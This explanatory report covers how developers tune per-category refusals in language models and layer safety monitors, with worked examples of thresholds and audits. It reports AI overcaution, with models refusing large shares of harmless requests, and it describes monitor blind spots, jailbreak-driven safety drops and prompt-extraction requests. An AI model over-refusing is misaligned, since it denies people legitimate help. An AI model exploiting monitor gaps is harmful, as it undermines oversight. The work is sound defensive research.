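None of these studies measured both useful transfer and over-refusal in the same model. To measure both, a developer could train one copy of a model to refuse only dangerous-pathogen work, then test it on chemical weapons, ordinary virology and everyday requests. Training a second copy with closely matched harmless questions added would show whether the over-refusal can be removed without losing the useful transfer. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a few hundred safety examples, so results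 may differ at larger scale. Deployed products can be more precise. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing a larger share of dangerous biology prompts without refusing more harmless ones, though Google may have achieved that with a separate classifier.

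## Adjusting refusals one category at a time

A developer whose model refuses too many virology questions may want to reduce refusals in that category without affecting others. More refusal training is poorly suited to this because its effects spread across categories. Researchers have therefore looked for controls that an operator can adjust after training, ideally one for each category.

### Refusal tokens

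Refusal tokens, a method from December 2024, build these controls into the model. For dangerous-pathogen work, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer puts a special pathogen token at the start of every training refusal that concerns dangerous pathogens. Refusals of cyberattack requests start with a cyber token instead.
2. The model learns to produce the right token before it refuses.
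3. When a user sends a request, the model calculates a probability for every token that could begin its reply, including the pathogen token.
4. If the pathogen token's probability is above a threshold, the reply starts with that token and the model refuses. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Request | Pathogen token | Cyber token | Both thresholds at 0.5 | Pathogen threshold cut to 0.2 |
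|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bird flu strain spread more easily | 0.90 | 0.00 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Measure how easily a bird flu strain spreads | 0.30 | 0.00 | Answer | Refuse |
| Explain how flu vaccines work | 0.02 | 0.00 | Answer | Answer |
| Explain how hackers get past a firewall | 0.00 | 0.30 | Answer | Answer |

Lowering the pathogen threshold changes the response to one borderline virology question but not to the firewall question. With a single refusal token, both questions would score 0.30, so a threshold of 0.2 would block both. The same problem appeared in the original experiments, where a single token raised refusals across all categories and separate tokens gave finer control.

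When a request fits two categories, a model with separate refusal tokens may fail to refuse because the probability is split between them. Suppose someone asks for malware that would make a laboratory's equipment release a pathogen, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.4. The model is 80% likely to start with a refusal token, but neither probability reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the request isn't refused. With a single token, it probably would have been. An operator can guard against this by also setting a threshold for the sum of the probabilities.

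*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that choosing a threshold with this method takes little compute, because the operator needs only the probability of the first token, not a full reply. To compare 20 thresholds on 10,000 test requests, the operator can calculate the probabilities once for each request and reuse them for every threshold, instead of generating up to 200,000 replies.

### Refusal directions

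Later work has looked at how models represent different kinds of refusal in their activations. A refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

r = average activations on requests the model should refuse − average activations on harmless requests

If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction r would be (4, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the two groups. Researchers can steer the model towards refusal by multiplying r by a number, called the steering strength, and adding the result to the model's activations while it writes a reply. To find a direction for one category, they include only refused requests from that category in the first average.

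Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, studied a version of Llama 3 8B already trained to use category tokens. They found separable directions for its categories and used them to steer the model towards refusal when a probe classified the request as harmful, and away from refusal otherwise. Across several benchmarks, the steered model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

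Much of the improvement may come from the probe, since it determines which way to push each request. A second version blended the category directions into one adjustment and also improved both rates. The gains therefore don't show that an operator could, for example, make the model stricter about violence without affecting its refusals on self-harm.

### Eleven directions with similar effects

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether distinct directions control refusal in distinct ways. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Some of these refusals concerned harm, such as crime and hate speech. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person.

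They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Hate speech and crime were the closest pair, at 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests scored only 0.13 against a general safety direction. Directions calculated from different samples of the same category scored at least 0.97, so random variation between samples doesn't explain these differences.

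The researchers then steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on the same 200 prompts, 100 that it should refuse and 100 that were harmless. Each cell in the table gives the share of each group that Gemma refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |
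| Crime | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |

Some directions need more steering strength than others, but they produce much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The crime direction at strength 30 has almost the same effect as the "person" direction at strength 60. At full strength, steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Results for a Llama and a Qwen model were mostly similar.

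Different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers, and it refuses whenever the first is above 1. The crime direction is (0.7, 0.7, 0) and the hate-speech direction is (0.7, 0, 0.7), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. A harmless virology question produces (0.5, 0, 0). Adding either direction raises the first number to 1.2, so the model refuses the question. The two directions change the other numbers differently, but those numbers don't affect whether the model refuses.

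Joad and colleagues found some evidence of a shared mechanism like this. They used sparse autoencoders to list the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal, and nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. The lists probably include many features that matter little, since an autoencoder uses only a few at a time. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that different steering methods work through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. They compared methods, not categories of refusal, but the result also suggests that many ways of producing refusal use the same mechanism.

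The steering results don't completely rule out separate control. The published rates are averages over the mixed set, so they could hide cases where a direction affected its own category first at low strength. The results also differed more between directions when Llama was steered gently. The crime direction raised Llama's refusals of prompts it should refuse by 16 percentage points, while the direction for incomplete requests raised them by only two. Over-refusals rose by four or five points in both cases.

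### Whether to refuse and how to refuse

The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the "person" direction, all its refusals of harmful prompts cited its own limits. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that an AI isn't capable of stealing. When they steered it along the professional-advice direction, all its refusals cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama and Qwen.

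In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (November 2026) tried to separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. They used the same Gemma model and gave it harmful requests and self-reference requests, such as asking it to reveal its hidden instructions. The model initially refused every request.

Suppressing features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests to 55% and left self-reference refusals at 100%. Suppressing the self-reference features reduced self-reference refusals to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. On these figures, each kind of refusal can be reduced with little effect on the other.

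But the 35% comes from a search for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the replies, formal refusals had fallen from 65% to 40% and deflections had risen from 35% to 50%. The tested model was still mostly withholding the information, so the adjustment had largely changed the form of its self-reference refusals. The effect on harmful requests was more substantial. Each test used at most 20 prompts per category, so a single prompt could move a rate by at least five points.

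The researchers also added the harmful-content direction to the activations for self-reference requests. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. A random change of the same size had no such effect. Adding the self-reference direction to the activations for harmful requests changed the wording much less. The harmful-content direction therefore seems to carry information about the wording of refusals as well as the category, although the phrases counted included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide".

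Even the category-specific features had side effects. Strengthening the harmful-content features made the model refuse eight of 50 ordinary questions and describe learning a language as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Suppressing those features about three-quarters of the way through the network affected self-reference replies almost as much as harmful ones, so a control that is specific to one category at one layer may not be at another.

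### A visible category may not be adjustable

A probe can detect a category if the activations contain information about it. Adjusting refusals for that category alone also requires the model's refusals to depend on that information separately from the information about other categories.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives an example of information that a model represents but that has little influence on refusal. A probe identified moral content in the activations of OLMo-3, an open model, with 100% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs to see which parts affected refusal. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what influenced it lay outside the broader moral content. The detailed test covered only OLMo-3, and a Llama model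 seemed to use broad moral content in refusal.

A probe might recognise dangerous-pathogen requests almost perfectly in a model whose refusals depend on a general signal of harm. Strengthening the pathogen signal might then have no effect on refusals, while strengthening the harm signal would also affect refusals of cybersecurity and self-harm requests. The developer could still use the probe as an external monitor with its own threshold.

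Some kinds of refusal do seem to be separable. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) changed how an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model handled politically sensitive topics while preserving its safety on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. *Steering to Say No* (2026) made models that read images and text more inclined to refuse questions outside a permitted subject, while their inclination to refuse questions within it stayed low. Both studies drew fairly broad distinctions, which are probably easier to control than the one between routine and dangerous virology.

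*C-ΔΘ* (2026) selectively changes a model's weights, with a target of refusing at most 10% of harmless requests. On crime, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused about 84% of harmful requests within that limit, but a 3-billion-parameter one refused only 67% and slightly exceeded it. Training on refusals alone was much less selective, as it was in the experiments by Xue and colleagues.

### A test for independent control

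To test whether refusal categories can be adjusted independently, a developer should adjust one category and measure refusals in all of them. For example, a test of stricter refusals on pathogens needs separate sets of pathogen requests, cyber requests, and harmless questions close to each category. The developer should choose the size of the adjustment using one batch of requests and measure its effects on another.

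The test should also include a single general control, set to produce the same rise in pathogen refusals. In this invented example, both controls raise pathogen refusals as the developer wanted, but only the category control has little effect on refusals in other categories.

| Share refused | Pathogen requests | Cyber requests | Harmless virology | Harmless security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
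| Pathogen control raised | 70% | 51% | 7% | 5% |
| General control raised | 70% | 69% | 15% | 14% |

The developer should repeat the test for each control, at several strengths and in both directions. The pathogen and cyber sets need plenty of borderline requests. If the model already refused 99% of the cyber requests, that rate could hardly rise, so the pathogen control would look independent even if it affected everything. The sets also need to be large, because at a refusal rate of 50% the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 requests and about three with 1,000.

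The test should also include disguised requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity (how far an adjustment affects only its target) into three parts. The model's general abilities should stay the same, and so should related behaviour, including under unfamiliar conditions such as jailbreaks.

They applied this framework to five methods for reducing over-refusal, using versions designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety score for ordinary harmful requests started at 0.97, and no method lowered it by more than 0.10. With jailbreak text in front of the requests, the score started at 0.55 and fell to between 0.25 and 0.36. A developer who tested only requests without jailbreak text would have missed most of the drop in safety.

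If no control passes the test, the developer can correct individual replies instead. *RISA* (2026) lets the model reply, checks whether it refused, and uses a separate verifier to assess the request. If the verifier's assessment gives strong evidence that the model made the wrong choice, the system generates a new answer or enforces a refusal. Otherwise, it keeps the reply. This avoids changing the model's behaviour on unrelated requests, but the result depends on how well the verifier can tell a virologist's ordinary question from a dangerous one.

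## Combining broad and narrow checks

A verifier that can distinguish a virologist's ordinary question from a dangerous one is likely to be a large model, and running it on every message would be expensive. Most messages have nothing to do with viruses, so developers run a cheaper, broader check first. This check escalates a small share of messages to the verifier, which judges each one against a detailed policy. The broad check can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because it escalates messages rather than refusing them.

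### The arithmetic of two stages

In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for dangerous help with biology. A topic filter escalates 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. A second stage then blocks 90% of the escalated harmful requests and 1% of the escalated harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
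| Escalated by the topic filter | 950 | 49,950 |
| Blocked by the second stage | 855 | about 500 |

Multiplying the two stages' rates gives an overall recall of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and an overall false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. If the filter costs 1 unit per request and the second stage costs 100, the total is 1,000,000 + 50,900 × 100, or about 6.1 million units. Running the second stage on every request would cost 100 million.

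The second stage never receives the 50 harmful requests that the filter let through, so even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 95%.

Most of the benefit of a topic filter is that it saves computation, 94% in this example. Without the filter, the second stage would catch about 900 harmful requests instead of 855, and it probably wouldn't block many more harmless ones, because requests about recipes and spreadsheets rarely look like pathogen work.

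If the filter were loosened to escalate 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the system would catch 36 more harmful requests. Compute would rise to about 11.1 million units, and the second stage would block up to 500 more harmless requests. That is at most about 14 false blocks per extra catch, which is worthwhile if missing a harmful request is as bad as 500 false blocks.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

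OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage system for biology that covers all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning models. A fast topic classifier decides whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model places the content in a written taxonomy and decides whether the user can safely see it. The system checks user messages, calls to external tools and the model's final answers.

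The taxonomy has three main levels:

- **Biological weaponization** is help with little or no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.
- **High-risk dual use** is help that would make it meaningfully easier to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use** is general explanation that wouldn't directly equip someone to do laboratory work.

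The first stage therefore uses a category as broad as "biology", and the second makes the finer distinctions that determine what to block. A student's virology homework would reach the reasoning monitor but should normally pass as low-risk.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

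Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80%, but that isn't an estimate of the system's real recall, because OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on all biology conversations, and its recall on the dangerous ones could be higher or lower. A false positive from the topic classifier wastes some computation, while one from the reasoning monitor can deny a user a harmless answer.

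For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a combined recall for the two stages of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, tested on a mixture of difficult real conversations and synthetic ones. These figures can't be used to measure progress since GPT-5, because the tests differ.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same two stages. The first now combines an updated version of the older topic classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, and it escalates content if any of them flags it. Escalating on any single flag is sensible here because a false alarm only leads to another check. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check tests whether it is harmful, and the answer continues if it isn't.

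SecureBio tested Astra on the BioTIER prompts with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The test doesn't show how much of either change came from the monitor rather than the model's training.

### How the cyber version differs

The cyber monitor has the same structure, with a topic classifier for cybersecurity and a separate taxonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) divides that taxonomy into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or running malware on someone else's system.

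OpenAI has changed how it responds to cyber flags more than once. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it moved users who looked suspicious to a less capable model. With GPT-5.4, it instead blocked individual messages if it had agreed not to retain the customer's data and the user hadn't joined its trusted access programme. In other cases, it monitored usage, then investigated and took action against malicious users. It probably treated these cases differently because it can't investigate conversations it hasn't kept.

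With GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the monitor to large-scale automated vulnerability research and to attacks that chain several exploits. OpenAI blocks help with both for ordinary users but allows it through trusted access, because defenders need it too. The biology monitor also blocks some work with legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

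The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* begins with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scores every exchange as the model writes, smoothing the score across neighbouring tokens so that one odd word is less likely to set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines both:

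final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything above zero. If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the probe's score is 3 instead, the final score is 0.3 and the system blocks the exchange, even though the classifier's score is still −3. In the researchers' tests, combining the scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so the probe probably added different information.

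The first stage of OpenAI's system escalates anything about biology, whether or not it looks harmful, while the first stage of Anthropic's looks for the same kind of harm as its second stage but has a low threshold. A topic filter like OpenAI's should be harder to fool with calm wording, since a hint about growing a virus is still about biology. But it also sends nearly all of a biologist's work to the second stage, which uses more compute.

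The next table compares Anthropic's final system with three earlier designs. Cost is relative to the previous generation, which checked questions and answers separately.

| System | Cost | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
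| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.050% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original classifiers in 2025, but slightly above the rates of the two previous designs. Adding the probe therefore saved computation but didn't reduce refusals. The refusal rate includes any refusals of harmful queries, so false positives were at most 0.050% of queries.

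In the design with two classifiers, the first checked every exchange, using about a third as much compute as the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier alone, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. A probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so using one as the first stage lowers the total to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

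In Google's version, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score and consult a larger language model only when the score falls between them, which saves money when the score is very high or very low. Widening that band raises the cost. The weakness is that the larger model never reviews the probe's confident mistakes, so a probe that reacts strongly to the topic of hacking could flag a student's question.

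### Choosing an action for each category

A monitor with a single threshold can still lead to different actions, because the application can apply a different rule to each category the monitor reports.

| Action | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block | OpenAI's monitor stops high-risk biology answers | Harmless users get nothing |
| Answer at a general level | GPT-5's training on dual-use topics | The answer may still reveal too much |
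| Send to a weaker model | Fable 5's fallback | Protection depends on the weaker model's limits |
| Log and investigate | OpenAI's later enforcement for some GPT-5.4 users | The first harmful answer gets through |
| Ask for verification | OpenAI's invitation to apply for trusted access | Honest users may lack the right credentials |

The best action depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it burdens harmless users. This example again assumes that a miss is as bad as 500 false blocks. For a harmless user, a general answer is 0.3 times as bad as a block, and it prevents 90% of the harm. Logging is 0.01 times as bad as a block and prevents 10% of the harm, because investigators sometimes ban an account before its owner has finished. The table shows the expected loss per 1,000 requests under these invented assumptions.

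| Chance of harm | Answer fully | Answer and log | Answer generally | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **50** | 55 | 305 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 250 | **235** | 325 | 1,000 |
| 0.9% | 4,500 | 4,060 | **747** | 991 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 22,510 | 2,785 | **950** |

Under these assumptions, the developer should answer fully when the chance of harm is below 0.02%, log up to about 0.07%, give a general answer up to about 1.4%, and block above that. The chance of harm in the earlier virology example is 0.9%, so a general answer is better than blocking or answering fully, and it would serve most students well enough.

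These results depend heavily on the assumption that a general answer prevents 90% of the harm. If it prevented only half, its expected loss at 0.9% would be about 2,550, which is more than the loss from blocking. A developer can estimate the percentage by asking experts how much a general answer would help someone with a harmful aim.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, verification greatly increased the help users could get. With standard access, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to prove that a vulnerability was exploitable. For verified defenders with an access level called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On a separate test of more arbitrary cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even at that level, so verification left some safeguards in place.

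The action can also apply to an account instead of a message. OpenAI's options include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to advanced capabilities and a ban. The company calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool for dual-use work, since a ban also blocks all of the person's harmless use.

### Dividing a false positive budget

Suppose a developer has three detectors, each for a different category of harm, and is willing to block 1% of harmless requests in total. It is better to allow each additional false positive in the category where accepting it would prevent the most harm than to divide the 1% equally, because an equal split gives a missed pathogen request the same weight as a missed scam.

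In this invented example, the harm at stake is the number of harmful requests multiplied by the severity of each.

| Category | Harmful requests | Severity | Harm at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Fraud | 100 | 1 | 100 |

As before, the scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. False positives are best divided among the categories when allowing one more would prevent the same amount of harm in each. For these curves, that means lowering the threshold by ln(10)/3, or about 0.77 standard deviations, for every tenfold rise in the harm at stake.

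| Category | Equal share of budget | Recall | Share by severity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | 0.333% | 61% | 0.908% | 74% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.333% | 61% | 0.087% | 45% |
| Fraud | 0.333% | 61% | 0.005% | 18% |

The harm from missed requests falls from about 4,300 to 3,250, or by 24%, and the shares still add up to 1%.

With this division, the fraud detector now misses 82% of fraud, so the developer might set a minimum recall for each category or log suspected fraud instead of blocking it. Logging affects harmless users less than blocking does, so a false positive that is only logged should count less against the budget.

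The other problem is that false positives can be concentrated in one subject. If biology makes up 5% of harmless traffic and all the pathogen detector's false positives fall there, the system will block about 18% of harmless biology questions. A second limit, on the false positive rate within each subject, would prevent this. The developer would then have to accept more misses, improve the detector or choose a milder action than blocking.

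The budget should apply to what users experience after the second stage. Applying it to first-stage escalations would force the filter to be strict, which would remove the main advantage of having two stages.

### When layering fails

A developer may narrow the first stage to reduce costs. Suppose the topic filter in the opening example now escalates only content that looks like dangerous-pathogen work. It sends 1% of harmless requests and 70% of harmful ones to the second stage, and the daily cost falls from 6.1 million units to about 2.1 million. If the second stage still catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, overall recall falls from 85.5% to 63%.

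Many of the usual measurements would look better after this change. The system would be cheaper to run and block fewer harmless requests, and the second stage's recall would still be 90%. The harmful requests that the filter now missed would tend to be those that don't look like pathogen work, such as a question about protein design that never names a virus. To detect these misses, the developer has to test the whole system on harmful requests and check a random sample of traffic that the filter didn't escalate.

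A cheap first stage makes this temptation stronger. In Anthropic's design with two classifiers, halving the escalated share would have saved only about 12% of the cost, because most of the money was spent on the first stage. With a nearly free probe as the first stage, halving the escalated share saves almost half the cost.

The effect of shared blind spots depends on how the layers are connected. A two-stage system blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the topic filter missed only requests that the second stage would have missed anyway, recall in the opening example would be 90%, higher than with independent errors. Shared false alarms do more harm in this system, because if alarming vocabulary sets off both stages, the second won't clear the harmless questions that the first escalated.

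When either layer can stop a request on its own, as with refusal training and a monitor, adding the second layer helps less if both miss the same requests. Stacking Karne's monitors gained little, partly because they often missed the same requests. The GPT-5.6 figures suggest a similar overlap between what checks on the user's prompt miss and what checks on the model's answer miss.

| | Prompt check | Answer check | Expected together if independent | Reported overall |
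|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

If all three recall figures come from the same examples, and a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a catch, then checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to cyber recall. Both checks use the same topic classifiers and reasoning monitor, so their catches should overlap to some extent. A differently trained detector would probably add more than running the same one again.

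Blind spots can also persist. OpenAI is less worried about a single missed biology answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated help, and it makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. At 80.6% recall, the chance of missing all of ten harmful cyber requests would be less than one in ten million if the misses were independent. But an attacker who finds a wording that works once can use it again, so the real chance could be far higher.

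## Auditing categories for false refusals and misses

An attacker who has found a wording that works is unlikely to tell the developer, and so is a harmless user who leaves after an unnecessary refusal. An audit should find both kinds of error and help to explain them. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the policy version, including the thresholds and the action for each label.
2. Sample real traffic and have people label it.
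3. Test harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones in every subcategory.
4. Reword both sets.
5. Measure recall on the harmful requests that the protected model would answer.
6. Decide whether to split, merge, redraw or retrain.

### Fixing the policy version

Counting one label differently can greatly change a classifier's score. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open classifiers on 79,331 texts. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 84%, when its "controversial" label was counted as unsafe. When that label was counted as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 47% and it dropped to tenth place, while its precision rose from 69% to 89%.

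A test can also include content that the policy doesn't cover. In the same study, Llama Guard missed about 19% of unsafe text about violence and self-harm but 83% of harassment, profanity and threats. Its list of hazards has no entry for swearing, so it seems likely that the model wasn't trained to flag it. Harsh and colleagues suspect that the model relies on keywords, but that seems less likely because keywords are enough to catch most profanity. An auditor should mark each test request as in or out of scope before running the test.

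The system may also change between tests. SecureBio reran four models on BioTIER in July 2026, weeks after first testing them. Marshall and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous and dual-use prompts fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's fell by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose sharply. None of its refusals came from a filter outside the model in May, but almost all did in July. An auditor should therefore record the date of each test and which safeguard produced each refusal.

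Over-refusal can change even when the categories and training data stay the same. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes enlarging a model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Over-refusal fell by 49% in relative terms, while the score on harmful requests fell by 3%.

### Sampling real traffic

Real traffic contains harmless requests that developers are unlikely to include in a safety test. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models simulate environments in text, a task with no obvious connection to safety. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of the items, Opus 5 refused 64%, and Fable 5 refused 80%. The error messages cited cyber restrictions for 99.4% of these refusals. Some items may have resembled security work, but a developer who tested only security questions wouldn't have expected these rates.

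Something as trivial as the order of the options can cause a refusal. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure outcome. In one task, about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first.

Traffic is much less useful for finding misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses a fifth of those, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged requests to find one miss. Developers therefore need to write or collect harmful test requests, though they can still use traffic to decide which subjects and writing styles to include.

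### A self-harm detector on chatbot traffic

A narrow detector that does well on its own test data can still do badly on a product's traffic. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm detector on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. They tested it on other posts from those forums and then on 20,000 labelled messages from internal chatbot logs.

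| | Reddit posts | Chatbot logs | Chatbot logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96% | 36% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 98% | 30% | 82% |

These rates imply that the logs contained 89 self-harm messages. The original detector caught 32 of them and also flagged 74 harmless messages. Its false positive rate was lower than on Reddit, but self-harm was so rare in the logs that 70% of its flags were wrong. Zhang and Ren describe such detectors as almost unusable because of false refusals.

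A false positive rate of 0.37% is about seven times the share of queries that Anthropic's whole two-stage system flagged in its trial. Together, 44 detectors with that rate and independent errors would block about 15% of harmless messages. The self-harm category was narrow from the start, so narrowness alone doesn't prevent over-refusal.

To improve the detector, Zhang and Ren ran it on chatbot logs, had people identify the false alarms, and retrained it with those as a third class. Surprisingly, adding harmless text also raised recall a lot. Perhaps the original detector had learned to tell a distressed forum post from teenage chat, and the new examples forced it to learn more about self-harm itself. The improvement may be overstated, because Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the retraining examples out of the test set.

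ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a later classifier that is also narrow but avoids part of this mismatch because it was built for the language of AI answers.

### What XSTest, OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench can reveal

XSTest uses 250 handwritten harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses requests because they sound dangerous. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Both benchmarks' original results are now mainly of historical interest.

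Current models rarely fail XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results for six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, run on several over-refusal tests in August 2026. Refusal rates on XSTest were between 0.4% and 2.8%, or one to seven of the 250 prompts. These are too few refusals to rank the models, but XSTest can still reveal damage from retraining, as it did with Karne's version of Qwen3Guard. Refusal rates were between 15% and 45% on FalseReject, a newer and harder test.

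On the hard part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Even if Anthropic retrained the model to never refuse a harmless request, users would still see most of these refusals, because the classifier causes them. An audit that reported only the combined 23.6% would not show how many refusals came from each source.

*SORRY-Bench* mainly tests for misses. Its developers merged the taxonomies of ten earlier tests and divided vague categories, so "illegal activities" became fraud, animal-related crimes and other specific offences. GPT-4 then sorted existing prompts into the new categories. Four researchers reviewed the prompts that didn't fit and added or divided categories until they agreed no more changes were needed. The final taxonomy has 44 categories.

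One reason for the division is that laws differ between countries. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, for example, while the US Constitution often protects it. Another is that a developer may want to allow some of the content. A company whose model gives legal advice can ignore the result for the legal advice category, but it can't easily remove legal advice from a single score for "illegal activities" or the whole test.

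SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for each category, so common subjects don't dominate the average. Earlier tests had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. But ten prompts are too few to estimate the miss rate in any one category precisely. Even if a model refused all ten, its true miss rate on similar requests could be as high as 26%. The published ranking, in which Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 were among the most cautious models, is also out of date.

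### Matching harmful and harmless requests

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses almost everything. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, separated the two with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set uses the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. They then calculated

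J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Of 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six others refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign requests, up from 32.9% for an earlier version, without refusing more of the dual-use ones.

A high J doesn't prove that a model refuses the right requests, because the dual-use labels come from official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. One prompt labeled dual-use asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. A developer whose policy depends on what the user wants to do would need different labels.

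Matched pairs are less useful if the harmless request is too easy to classify. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) pairs each harmful instruction with a harmless one that has the same structure but a different subject, such as making a bomb and making a cake. A classifier that flags any mention of bombs would get both right. A better counterpart would ask how police make a bomb safe.

### BioTIER as an audit by fine taxonomy

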